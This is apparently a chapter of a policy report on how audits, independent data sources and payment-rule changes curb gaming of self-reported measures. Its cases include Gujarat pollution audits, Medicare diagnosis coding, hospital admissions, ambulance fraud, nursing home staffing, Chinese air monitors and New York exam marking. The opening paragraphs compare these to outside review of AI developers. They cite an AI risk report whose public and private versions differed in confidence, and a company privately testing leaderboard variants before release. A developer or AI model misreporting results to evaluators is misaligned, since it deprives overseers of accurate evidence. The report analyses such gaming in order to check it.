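Medicare researchers can estimate average coding intensity because they have records from almost all private plans and a comparison group in traditional Medicare. Researchers have no similar records or comparison group for AI developers. The known cases came to light because a company gave an evaluator access, researchers collected data from a public website, or employees objected in public.

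METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and no such reviews for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Two of the five, on the February and August sections about automated research, criticised Anthropic's evidence or wording. That proportion can't be used as an estimate for the industry, because all five reviews concern one company that agreed to them, and because weak evidence is a different fault from uninformative wording. A count of known problems would also make the most open company look the worst, since a case like the one in August can be found only if a developer lets someone compare its private and public reports.

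A single case can still establish that something happened and how. Two versions of one Anthropic report described the same acceleration with different degrees of confidence, and Meta tested at least 27 variants before a release. Even in the leaderboard study, which has the most data, the researchers could count the private tests but not measure what Meta gained from them, because they never saw the private variants' final scores. LMArena should have those scores, and could calculate how far each published score exceeded the average of the same company's private tests and how much of that difference remained after new votes came in.

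## Audits after the fact: what trials and enforcement records show

AI companies can decide whether to let an outside evaluator in. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had even more control, because they chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a randomised trial, about half of the factories lost both powers, and comparing them with the rest gives better evidence on audits than any of the Medicare studies.

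### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. For the plants in the trial, a certified private firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water leaving the plant, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. The rules let the regulator close a plant that breaks the limits and disqualify an auditor who lies. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

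The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
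- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7 percent of these plants over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Auditors put 73 percent of the plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the colleges found 19 percent in that range. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests many auditors wrote down a passing figure without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

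Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so a better selection of firms can't explain the improvement.

More honest reports also led some plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports put the worst polluters at much greater risk of punishment than plants slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in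 over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reports. The estimate depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues have good reason to think those readings were real, since the same plants had polluted heavily before.

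The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, an auditor who received a higher fee without repeat readings could keep the extra money and go on inventing results. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants or auditors might have found ways to influence the colleges too.

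### Medicare's audits of diagnoses

Private Medicare plans do not choose or pay the auditors who check the diagnoses they report. In a risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audit, CMS picks a contract, samples its members and asks the insurer for the medical records behind their diagnoses. Coders then check whether a record from a qualifying visit supports each diagnosis. The insurer still chooses which records to send, whereas in Gujarat the colleges took new measurements.

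For most of the program's history, RADV audits were too rare and recovered too little money for insurers to worry about. CMS recovered $13.7 million from the 37 contracts it audited for 2007, an average of about $370,000 per contract. It audited no payments for 2008, 2009 or 2010, then again audited a small number of contracts for each year from 2011 to 2013.

In 2023 CMS issued a rule that would have made the audits far more costly to insurers. Starting with payments for 2018, CMS would extrapolate the error rate in a sample to the whole contract. By the earlier arithmetic, this matters more than the number of contracts audited. CMS also decided not to apply the fee-for-service adjuster, a deduction it had promised insurers in an earlier policy.

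The adjuster would allow for mistakes in traditional Medicare's claims. Suppose those claims list an illness for 1,000 people, but only 900 have it. Those 900 cost an extra $2,000 each, and the other 100 cost nothing extra. The extra cost averages $1,800 per code, so CMS pays plans that amount for each one. A plan with the same error rate receives $1.8 million for 1,000 codes, which exactly covers the extra cost of its 900 patients with the illness. If it must repay the money for the 100 false codes, it is left with $1.62 million for the same care. Insurers therefore argue that CMS should demand repayment only for errors beyond the normal rate in traditional Medicare. But traditional claims also leave out many real illnesses, which pushes other payment amounts up, so the right deduction is hard to work out and might be small.

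In September 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. Crowell's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025), an alert from a law firm that advises insurers, says the reasons were procedural. CMS had proposed in 2018 to drop the adjuster, but in 2023 it justified the decision with different arguments that the public had not had a chance to comment on. The judge added that insurers had relied on the old policy for years and could face enormous unforeseen costs. He did not decide whether CMS may drop the adjuster or apply a new policy to payments already made, so CMS could try again with a new proposal.

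The government appealed in November 2025. Both sides had filed their main briefs by late May 2026, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, and the appeals court had not ruled by early June.

The annulment came as CMS was expanding the audits. CMS had announced that it would audit every contract instead of a selection, sample up to 200 members, use AI in the reviews, accept fewer records for each diagnosis and give insurers less time to send them. Crowell thought that CMS might suspend audits of payments for 2018 and later, or continue them while it worked on a new rule. Either way, the expanded audits would recover little money without extrapolation, because CMS would collect only for the sampled members. In the earlier example of a plan with 50,000 members, that would be 40 cents of every $100 in false payments.

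### Codes selected because they look wrong

The inspector general of the US health department has instead audited diagnosis codes that other data make doubtful, such as the acute stroke codes described earlier, which had no matching hospital stay. In these targeted audits, medical records did not support about 70 percent of the high-risk codes.

That figure covers only codes that were audited because they looked suspicious, though it is sometimes mistaken for the error rate across Medicare Advantage. If 2 percent of all codes look suspicious and 70 percent of those are wrong, while 5 percent of the remaining codes are wrong, the overall error rate is 6.3 percent. Most of that total comes from the 5 percent rate, which targeted audits don't measure.

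Targeting is still an efficient way to find errors. With these numbers, an auditor who reads the charts for 200 suspicious codes will find about 140 errors, while one who reads 200 charts at random will find about 13. But the auditor who targeted the suspicious codes can extrapolate only to similar codes. To estimate what a plan owes in total, CMS also needs a representative sample of the plan's other codes.

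### Why a plan can pass an audit and still be overpaid

Neither kind of audit addresses accurate diagnoses. If the chart of the 80-year-old man in MedPAC's example supports a diagnosis of vascular disease, an auditor has to approve the code, and the plan keeps the extra $3,620. Thorough coding of this kind still pushes payments above their intended level.

If a plan's risk scores are 14 percent higher than the scores its members would have in traditional Medicare, and unsupported codes account for 4 of those points, a perfect audit of every member would still leave the scores about 10 percent too high. Nobody knows how much of the real difference comes from unsupported codes.

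Stricter audits might even lead insurers to record more diagnoses. An insurer that fears losing payments for badly documented diagnoses could pay doctors to write more thorough notes, and those notes might support additional codes. The error rate would then fall while the average risk score stayed the same or rose. Reducing payments for accurate coding requires changing the payment formula, for example by dropping whole classes of diagnosis.

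### What happened when Medicare audited hospital admissions

Hospitals have faced a much more active audit program. In 2011 Medicare told private firms called recovery audit contractors to look for patients whom hospitals had admitted unnecessarily. A nurse or medical coder at the firm read the patient's records and decided whether the admission was justified. If it wasn't, Medicare generally took back the whole payment. At the program's peak, the contractors audited 4 percent of all admissions. In 2011, they found an overpayment in 37 percent of their manual reviews.

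Four contractors each audited hospitals in one region of the country, some much more aggressively than others. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) measured the effect of auditing by comparing hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border. At one Oklahoma hospital, the contractor audited 1.44 percent of admissions, while the contractor across the border in Kansas audited an average of 5.42 percent at nearby hospitals. Before 2011, hospitals on the two sides had followed similar trends.

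A hospital's admissions were 1.9 percent lower by 2012 for each extra percentage point of its admissions that a contractor audited in 2011. Stays of two days or less, which Medicare most suspected of being unnecessary, fell by 4.6 percent, while longer stays hardly changed. Admissions stayed lower in 2014 and 2015, after Medicare had scaled back the audits.

By 2015, one extra percentage point of auditing had cost Medicare about $88,000 per hospital in contractor fees and saved it $2.08 million, a return of about $24 per dollar. Reclaimed payments made up only $232,000 of the savings. The other 89 percent came from deterrence, meaning admissions that no longer took place. These figures assume that Medicare gave back 68 percent of the reclaimed money in a settlement with hospitals that had appealed. If it had kept everything, the return would have been $29 per dollar, and deterrence would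 have accounted for 72 percent of the savings.

Medicare's evaluations had counted only the money recovered, so they missed most of the benefit. They also left out what the audits cost hospitals, which Shi estimated at $178 to $218 for every $1,000 Medicare saved. Adding these costs to the contractors' fees reduces the return to about $3.80 per dollar, or $4.70 if Medicare had kept all the reclaimed money. Most of the hospitals' extra spending came in 2011, which suggests they spent more on training, consultants and software than on answering each audit. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install software that compares a patient's record with Medicare's rules while doctors are deciding whether to admit. Those hospitals still had the software when the audits slowed, which may be why admissions did not recover.

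### Did the audits harm patients?

Fewer admissions are a saving only if the patients did not need them. To test this, Shi used a 2013 rule that stopped contractors from questioning the need for a stay that lasted past two midnights. A patient who arrives at 11:30 pm and leaves 25 hours later has stayed past two midnights, but one who arrives at 12:30 am and stays just as long has stayed past only one, so a contractor can audit that admission. The two patients are likely to be about equally ill.

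In Florida's emergency departments, the new rule made patients who arrived shortly after midnight 0.7 percentage points less likely to be admitted than those who arrived shortly before. They were 0.7 percentage points more likely to stay for observation, an increase of 14 percent, and no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Moderately ill patients were also no more likely to return, though their chance of admission fell by as much as a quarter. Return visits are an imperfect measure of harm because the Florida data do not record deaths after discharge. A rougher analysis of national Medicare claims found no increase in deaths either.

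These results help explain why hospitals came to use observation so much more, a question the studies of readmissions left open. Contractors' audits were one of several suspected causes, and Shi shows that a higher risk of an audit does move patients from admission to observation. This shift may have made little difference to the patients, but it affected the readmission measure, which ignores observation stays. An audit program meant to reduce unnecessary spending therefore made another of Medicare's evaluations less complete.

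The audits may also have reduced upcoding. Hospitals that faced more audits recorded fewer diagnoses per admission, even though they had stopped admitting some milder cases, which presumably left them with sicker patients. Contractors could correct a hospital's coding as well as reject an admission, so hospitals had a reason to be careful about both.

### Lawsuits compared with approval in advance

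Audits and lawsuits are ways to recover money that Medicare has already paid, which is difficult if the company has spent it. Medicare's experience with ambulances can be used to compare this approach with checking claims before payment.

Dialysis patients usually travel to a clinic three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if a patient has no other safe way to get there, but some companies used ambulances as taxis for patients who could walk. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) counted 37.5 million non-emergency rides to and from dialysis between 2003 and 2017, which cost $7.7 billion. The government brought criminal cases against some companies and civil cases against others. In December 2014, it also began to require advance approval for regular riders, first in three states and then in five more and Washington, DC. Medicare would not pay unless the company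 sent in documents showing that the patient needed an ambulance.

Because these measures reached different places at different times, the researchers could estimate the effect of each over the following two years:

- Approval in advance reduced payments for these rides by 68 percent, almost immediately.
- A district's first criminal case reduced them by 19 percent, although this estimate is only marginally significant.
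- A district's first civil case had no detectable effect.

A dishonest company's incentives help explain the difference. Eliason and colleagues estimate that a company suspected of fraud had a 2.4 percent chance of facing a criminal case between 2007 and 2014, and a 3.8 percent chance of facing a civil one. Even when the government won, it often could not collect all it was owed. In the 27 cases where the researchers could find out what had been repaid, it recovered an average of 51 percent, and in 11 of them less than 20 percent. Given these odds and recovery rates, the expected financial cost of fraud was about $72,000 per company. The companies that the government took to court had each received about $5.4 million from Medicare.

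Criminal cases probably did more than civil ones because an owner can still go to prison after the company has spent all its money. Payments to prosecuted companies fell almost to zero, but this accounted for only about 15 percent of the total reduction. Most of the reduction came from companies that had not been charged.

When Medicare requires approval in advance, it doesn't have to recover money because it never pays it out. In the pilot states, this system reduced spending by more than $300 million in two years. Running it nationwide was estimated to cost $38 million in the first year and $29 million a year after that. Medicare extended it to the whole country in 2022.

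A 68 percent drop is large enough that some patients who needed an ambulance may have lost their rides. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* (Contreary, Asher and Coopersmith, 2022) cites a 2006 inspector general's report, which found that only 20 percent of non-emergency trips lacked proper documentation. But that figure covers all kinds of trips, dialysis rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, and the pilot began in states with unusually heavy use. Eliason and colleagues found no meaningful fall in the number of dialysis sessions patients attended and no increase in hospital stays or deaths, even among patients who had previously taken at least 100 rides. The patients who kept their rides were also sicker on average than earlier riders. These findings are good evidence against serious harm, but some patients may have had to make a harder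 journey or rely on relatives.

Fraud was a crime throughout the period, so the study measures only the effect of bringing another case, not the effect of having a law. There might have been much more fraud without any threat of prosecution.

### Why whistleblowers may deter insurers better than ambulance companies

Many civil fraud cases begin with a whistleblower. Under the False Claims Act, a company that overbills a federal health program can owe up to three times the damage. A person with evidence of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Leder-Luis, who also worked on the ambulance study, found that these whistleblower cases deterred about $7 of spending for every dollar paid in settlements, according to Shi.

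That seems to conflict with the finding that civil cases did nothing to reduce ambulance fraud, but his separate work dealt with large institutions, which have money to pay a settlement and usually want to stay in business. A small ambulance company can close and leave the government with nothing to collect. The civil cases in that work cost the government only about $243,000 each, so they could pay for themselves many times over against a hospital chain and still achieve little against a small ambulance company.

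Large Medicare insurers are much more like the hospital chain. They can't easily disappear, and a fine of three times the false payments would be worth avoiding even if the chance of a case were fairly low. Whistleblowers can also supply evidence that a chart audit can't, such as an instruction to add a diagnosis that a manager knew was wrong. Whistleblowers are less help against thorough but accurate coding, which is legal.

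### Which checks changed behaviour

The table sets out the main differences between these programs.

| Check | How many cases it reached | What a bad result cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat pollution readings in Gujarat | 20% of readings | Lower pay for the auditor in year two | False passes fell by about 80% |
| Audits of hospital admissions | 4% of admissions at the peak | Usually the whole payment for the stay | About 2% fewer admissions per extra point audited |
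| Approval in advance for ambulances | All regular riders | No payment for the ride | Payments fell by 68% |
| Criminal cases against ambulance companies | 2.4% of suspect companies in eight years | Prison, plus whatever the government could collect | Payments fell by 19% |
| Civil cases against ambulance companies | 3.8% of suspect companies in eight years | Whatever the government could collect | No detectable change |
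| RADV audits for 2007 | 37 contracts | Repayment for sampled members | $13.7 million recovered |

The number of cases checked does not by itself explain the results. Hospitals responded strongly even though audits reached only one admission in 25. One reason is that the contractors concentrated on certain kinds of stay, so a doubtful one-day admission had a well-above-average risk of being audited. Another is that a hospital that loses its payment has already spent money treating the patient, whereas an insurer that repays the money for a false diagnosis only gives back what it gained by submitting the code.

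In all the programs that clearly worked, the evaluated party could not choose the auditor or set the auditor's pay. How the auditors were paid seems to matter less. Gujarat's auditors received a flat fee and later a bonus for accuracy, while Medicare's contractors kept 9 to 12.5 percent of the payments they corrected. A commission encourages auditors to look hard for errors, but also to reject reasonable admissions, and hospitals appealed so many decisions that Medicare offered to settle. The accuracy bonus avoids this problem because auditors lose by overstating pollution as well as by understating it.

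Independent audits deter insurers only if the penalty is large enough to matter. CMS has always controlled RADV audits, but an insurer that expects to repay a few hundred thousand dollars every few years has little reason to change how it codes diagnoses.

The source of the evidence matters too, but it doesn't have to be perfect, as approval in advance shows. Ambulance companies still supplied the documents, but a doctor who normally gained nothing from the ride had to sign them. Medicare could similarly pay for acute stroke codes only after finding a matching hospital stay. That would be harder for a condition such as depression, which often leaves no record outside the notes of the doctor who diagnosed it.

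## Changing where the data come from: measured results

An audit checks a record after the evaluated party has written it. An evaluator can also change which information counts towards the score, so that inflated entries raise it less or not at all. The four main ways to do this are to drop the inputs that are easiest to inflate, correct every total by a fixed percentage, require entries to be linked to an independent event, and collect the data from another source. Unlike audits, these changes can reduce payments for coding that is accurate but unusually thorough. They can also discard true information, and the evaluator has to weigh that loss against the reduction in inflation.

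### Dropping the diagnoses that are easiest to add

The formula that Medicare phased in from 2024, version 28 (V28), gives less weight to easily manipulated data, in line with the theory. It drops many diagnoses that plans recorded more often than traditional Medicare did, and it limits the value of others. For example, MedPAC had found that plans recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, but diabetes with complications far more often. Under V28, Medicare pays the same for both, so a plan gains nothing by coding a patient's diabetes as complicated.

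MedPAC measured the effect by calculating the 2024 risk scores under both formulas. Under the old formula, people in private plans had scores about 18 percent higher than similar people in traditional Medicare. V28 reduced that gap to about 9 percent, a difference of 8.8 percentage points before rounding. Medicare based only a third of each payment on V28 that year, but Johnson estimates that payments would have been $10 billion higher without it.

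The reduction was generally larger for insurers that had coded more heavily, as MedPAC's figures show.

| Coding intensity under the old formula | Share of members | Average change under V28, in points |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% below traditional Medicare | 0.2% | +0.3 |
| 0 to 10% below | 4.8% | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | 9.1% | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | 19.3% | −5.5 |
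| 15 to 20% above | 30.8% | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | 1.5% | −23.3 |

The one large exception to this pattern was the group of insurers that had coded only 0 to 5 percent more than traditional Medicare. They lost 7.9 points, which left them below it on average. The effect could also differ greatly between insurers with similar totals, depending on which diagnoses they had recorded. Three insurers had coding intensity between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under the old formula, but 11.8, 8.6 and 0.5 percent under V28. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) found similar variation in 2021 data, with scores 5.8 percent lower on average under the new formula.

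When CMS drops a diagnosis from its payment formula, it stops paying extra for the true cases as well as the doubtful ones. Suppose 30 percent of one plan's members have a certain disease, 10 percent of another's do, and every diagnosis is accurate. If the formula ignores the disease, the first plan receives nothing for the extra cost of its members and has a reason to discourage people with the disease from joining.

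MedPAC's estimate of 8.8 points does not measure this loss. In a preliminary analysis of 2024 bids, *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level* (Johnson, 2026) found that, after adjusting for risk scores and local costs, a plan at the 90th percentile still bid 40 percent more than one at the 10th. Some of that gap reflects efficiency and profit, but some plans may have expensive members whose illnesses the formula misses. Medicare also can't keep dropping diagnoses indefinitely, because age, sex and similar facts explain little of the variation in people's care costs.

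### How far insurers may adapt

The 2024 scores came from diagnoses made in 2023, before V28 had affected any payment. MedPAC expected insurers to start adapting immediately and projected that the two formulas would differ by only 6.9 points in 2024. The actual difference was 8.8 points, which shows no sign of early adaptation, but insurers had had little time to adapt.

Insurers still have many codes to work with. For the 10 conditions that Johnson examined, codes that V28 dropped accounted for 30 percent of the difference in coding rates. The other 70 percent came from codes that still count, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. Just 29 of the codes that still count accounted for 52 percent of the total difference.

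Recorded illness can differ greatly from other evidence, as it does for obesity. MedPAC cites an analysis by Kronick and colleagues that found obesity listed 96 percent more often in private plans' payment data than in traditional Medicare's. Oseran and colleagues used medical records and laboratory results and found that obesity was no more common among private plans' members than among people in traditional Medicare.

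According to Georgetown CHIR, companies already sell training, coding manuals and AI tools designed for V28. Insurers have adapted to a new formula before. MedPAC found that coding intensity grew faster than usual between 2014 and 2016, when Medicare dropped a smaller set of diagnoses.

Under the old formula, coding intensity grew by about 1.6 points a year between 2019 and 2023, but by only 0.7 points from 2023 to 2024. Under V28, it would return to its old level in less than six years at the faster rate, or almost 13 at the slower one. MedPAC's projection of 10 percent for 2026 uses the slower rate and does not explicitly account for insurers' response to V28. Adler and colleagues identify that response as a subject for further research, and the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has announced a project comparing the two formulas, *Trends, Patterns, and Key Comparisons Related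 to CMS-HCC Risk Adjustment*.

### Why a uniform deduction is unfair to restrained coders

From 2010 to 2013, Medicare deducted a fixed 3.41 percent from every private plan's risk scores. Congress then set a minimum deduction of about 4.9 percent, which rose to 5.9 percent by 2018 and will stay there until Medicare bases its formula on private plans' own data.

A plan's position after the deduction depends on how heavily it codes:

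net effect = (1 + coding intensity) × (1 − deduction) − 1

A plan breaks even under the current 5.9 percent deduction if its coding is about 6.3 percent heavier than traditional Medicare's. The table compares this deduction with the 9.3 percent that MedPAC estimates would offset average coding intensity in 2026.

| Plan's coding compared with traditional Medicare | Net effect of a 5.9% deduction | Net effect of a 9.3% deduction |
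|---|---|---|
| The same | −5.9% | −9.3% |
| 5% heavier | −1.2% | −4.8% |
| 10% heavier | +3.5% | −0.2% |
| 20% heavier | +12.9% | +8.8% |

The higher deduction would correct total payments, but plans that code like traditional Medicare would lose even more, and the heaviest coders would still gain substantially. In 2024, about half of the insurers MedPAC studied lost money from the deduction, but eight of the 10 largest still gained from their coding.

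Heavier coding also brings a plan more money for extra benefits, because Medicare compares the plan's bid with a ceiling that rises with its risk score. In MedPAC's example, three plans cover the same people at a cost of $900 a month per member. The first has a middling quality rating and a risk score of 0.97, and it receives $15 a month per member for extra benefits. The second has the same rating but codes more heavily, which raises its score to 1.03, and it receives $52. The third has the top rating and a score of 0.97, and it receives $49, so the plan that codes more heavily can offer more extra benefits than the plan with the top rating.

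The deduction also does little to discourage coding. A plan keeps 94.1 percent of the value of every diagnosis it adds, so in the inflation model the reward b falls by only 5.9 percent. Because the percentage is fixed, it doesn't keep up when coding grows. MedPAC estimates reported by KFF show that the coding intensity left over after the deduction rose from 2 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2023.

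A deduction that rose with each insurer's own coding would be fairer and would weaken the incentive to code more. Several organisations and companies asked Medicare for a tiered version in early 2026, and Johnson lists one as an option MedPAC could study. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) kept the uniform 5.9 percent deduction, which the agency judged sufficient.

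Tiers would be harder to set accurately than a national average. If an insurer does attract sicker people, MedPAC's method counts some of their illness as heavy coding, and a tiered deduction would take away money meant for their care. A uniform deduction avoids this error because it leaves plans' relative scores unchanged. This preserves real differences in how sick their members are, along with any false ones.

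In a letter to CMS published by Brookings (2026), the economist Matthew Fiedler agrees that a tailored deduction would be better but says it would be hard to design. He argues that the lack of one is a poor reason to keep the uniform deduction too low, because that makes payments less accurate on average.

### Requiring a visit behind each diagnosis

For 2027 payments, Medicare will stop counting most diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, in which insurers search old records for diagnoses and submit them without tying them to a specific visit. MedPAC (2026) supported the change in a letter, explaining that unlinked records don't contain enough information to check whether a diagnosis came from an eligible visit or hospital stay, so CMS has had to rely on insurers to submit only diagnoses that qualify.

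CMS tried to match the 88.8 million unlinked records that insurers submitted for 2023 with records of actual visits, looking for the same patient and billing provider and a date within three days. About 85 percent, or 75 million, had no match, so CMS could not tell which service had produced those diagnoses. A missing match doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, since the insurer may have failed to report a visit or entered the wrong provider.

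The new rule has one exception. If a member switches from one private insurer to another, the new insurer can still use unlinked records, because it may be unable to connect a diagnosis to a visit that the previous insurer reported. The exception does not cover people who join from traditional Medicare. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) projects that the change will reduce payments by 1.53 percent on average, compared with 1.78 percent without the exception. Georgetown CHIR estimated that a 1.53 percent cut would save $7.12 billion.

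Most commenters opposed the proposal unless it included exceptions. They warned that Medicare would lose valid diagnoses when an insurer couldn't match its records for technical reasons, and that smaller plans would suffer most. Some chronic illnesses may also produce no billed visit in a given year. CMS replied that insurers must report every service, billed or not, and can attach a chart review to that report. This is a reasonable answer for visits that were never billed, but when a plan gets no usable record from a doctor's office, a true diagnosis will still drop out of the score.

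Fiedler worries that the rule may remove too few diagnoses. In 2022, only about 13,000 people, fewer than 0.1 percent of private plan members, had an unlinked chart review but no recorded visit. Some insurers already link nearly all their chart reviews, which suggests that others could do so once money depends on it. If a chart review can't be linked, the insurer can ask a doctor or a visiting nurse to record the diagnosis again.

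These figures and CMS's 85 percent come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. CMS looked for a visit to the same provider at about the same time, while Fiedler's figure counts any visit during the year. If a woman saw an eye doctor in March and has an unlinked diagnosis from a heart clinic in June, the diagnosis would fail CMS's test but pass Fiedler's. Her insurer can't properly link the heart diagnosis to the eye appointment, but it may find an unreported visit to the heart clinic, or have a nurse confirm the diagnosis at her home.

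If insurers recaptured half of the excluded diagnoses, the 1.53 percent saving would shrink to about 0.77 percent. Insurers would also spend money on new software and extra visits, and pass some of that cost on through their bids. Fiedler thinks the change could do more harm than good if recapture is common, because a higher uniform deduction could reduce payments without these costs. CMS says its purpose is to make the data reliable, not to reach a particular saving. Even recaptured diagnoses would be easier to audit, because auditors could use the link to find the right visit.

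Insurers will have plenty of time to respond to the rule. Rajan's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (2026), a CMS memo, says the agency will send insurers reports in November 2026 that mark each diagnosis the rule excludes. Insurers can submit data for these payments until at least the end of January 2028. CMS will apply the rule in mid-2027 and then correct the payments it made from January to June. The first real results are therefore still months away, and CMS won't calculate final scores until about June 2028.

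Even if the projection is right, the rule may only keep the coding gap from growing in 2027. CMS expects the underlying coding trend to raise private plans' scores by 2.5 percent that year. Its yearly adjustment to keep the average score in traditional Medicare at 1 lowers them by 1.12 percent, and the chart review rule lowers them by another 1.53 percent, for a net fall of 0.15 percent. Fiedler did the same calculation for the original proposals and got a fall of 2.4 percent, but those included an updated formula that CMS did not adopt.

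### Payroll records in nursing homes

American nursing homes used to report their own staffing levels around the time of their yearly inspection. Regulators rarely audited the figures, and a home could add staff for the few weeks the report covered. In 2016 CMS began collecting daily staffing data tied to payroll, and since April 2018 it has used them in its public ratings of nursing homes, according to Vanderbilt Health.

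Geng and colleagues compared the two sources for April 2017 to March 2018, in a study that HealthDay News (2019) summarises. Of 15,399 homes, 70 percent reported more staff than their payroll data showed, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. The gap was largest at for-profit homes and smallest at government-run ones.

False reporting is only part of the explanation. David Grabowski, one of the researchers, said in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) that staffing really was unusually high around inspections. A home could report accurately for those weeks and still give a misleading picture of the year. Barbara Bowers, a nursing professor, said in WPR's *Nursing home staffing varies greatly* that misreporting was sometimes deliberate, but that homes often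 just didn't keep track.

*Comparing staffing levels in the Online Survey Certification and Reporting* examined 941 Texas nursing homes in 2002 and found that average staffing was higher in their self-reports than in their audited cost reports.

Nursing homes still submit the payroll data themselves, so the data aren't fully independent. But they are harder to inflate because homes create payroll records to pay their staff. To invent a nurse's shift convincingly, a home would have to falsify records that employees, accountants and tax authorities may also see. In the inflation model, this raises the cost c. Daily data also removed the benefit of adding staff only for the inspection, and showed large day-to-day swings and low staffing at weekends.

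The new data have gaps too. CMS (2023) leaves a home out of the public files if its staffing figures for the quarter look aberrant. This keeps out obvious errors, but it could also hide a home whose staffing really is extreme. Payroll hours don't measure how well staff looked after residents. According to McKnight's, Grabowski pointed out that homes still report other measures themselves, such as pain and pressure ulcers, and urged CMS to audit these more.

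The comparison shows that the old figures were too high, but not that the change led homes to hire more nurses. Researchers would need to track staffing before and after the ratings began to depend on payroll data to show that.

### Automatic air monitors in Chinese cities

In China, local officials used to report air pollution to a central government that judged them partly on the results. Automatic monitoring, introduced in 2014, showed how much they had been underreporting, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

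Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, made 654 comparisons of reported air pollution before and after monitoring became automatic, which happened on different days in different cities. The air in a city usually changes little from one day to the next, so a sudden jump in reported pollution on the day of the switch suggests that the change in measurement caused it. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings are correct, the old ones were about 26 percent too low.

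Different equipment might explain some of the jump, since an automatic monitor and a manual sample need not agree exactly. But in an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues report that underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. A difference between instruments could perhaps vary with pollution, but there is no obvious reason it would vary with income.

Better data also seem to have changed people's behavior. After the switch, online searches for face masks and air filters increased, and such searches are good predictors of purchases. Residents had apparently been protecting themselves too little because the official figures understated pollution.

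The main drawback is that the new figures aren't comparable with the old ones. Joining them into one series would make pollution appear to rise by a third overnight, much as the longer hospital claim form made patients suddenly appear sicker. Researchers can correct for the average jump, but underreporting varied between cities, so one national correction would be wrong for many of them. A fixed monitor also measures only the air around it, so local officials could still improve its readings by cleaning nearby streets more often than the rest of the city.

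### Who marks the exam

High school students in New York need to pass exams called the Regents to graduate. For years, teachers at each student's own school marked the exams. State rules required schools to re-mark some maths and science exams if the score was just below a pass.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found that too few students had scores just below the pass marks and too many had scores just above them. Without manipulation, the number of students at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next. They estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 percent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short. The pattern disappeared after the state ended the second marking in 2011 and New York City then moved marking away from students' own schools.

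Marking only the failures again would have raised scores even if every teacher had been honest. Suppose two students both deserve exactly the pass mark, but the first marker gives one two points too few and the other two points too many. The first student fails, has the exam marked again and passes. Nobody looks at the second student's exam again, so that error stays. An insurer that searches charts for missing diagnoses but never for wrong ones produces the same bias.

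The reforms also affected students' later schooling. An inflated pass had made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses. The researchers think that it helped students who might have dropped out and hurt stronger students, who moved on without a good grasp of the basics. Accurate marking took away a second chance that some students had needed. It also removed the judgement of a teacher who knew the student, which the exam was never supposed to measure.

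### Counting days under observation

An evaluator of hospital readmissions can make relabelling pointless without a new source of data by counting observation stays as well as admissions. A hospital then can't improve its result by moving a returning patient from one category to the other. When Sabbatini and colleagues recalculated readmissions this way, the apparent improvement for the penalised conditions shrank by more than half.

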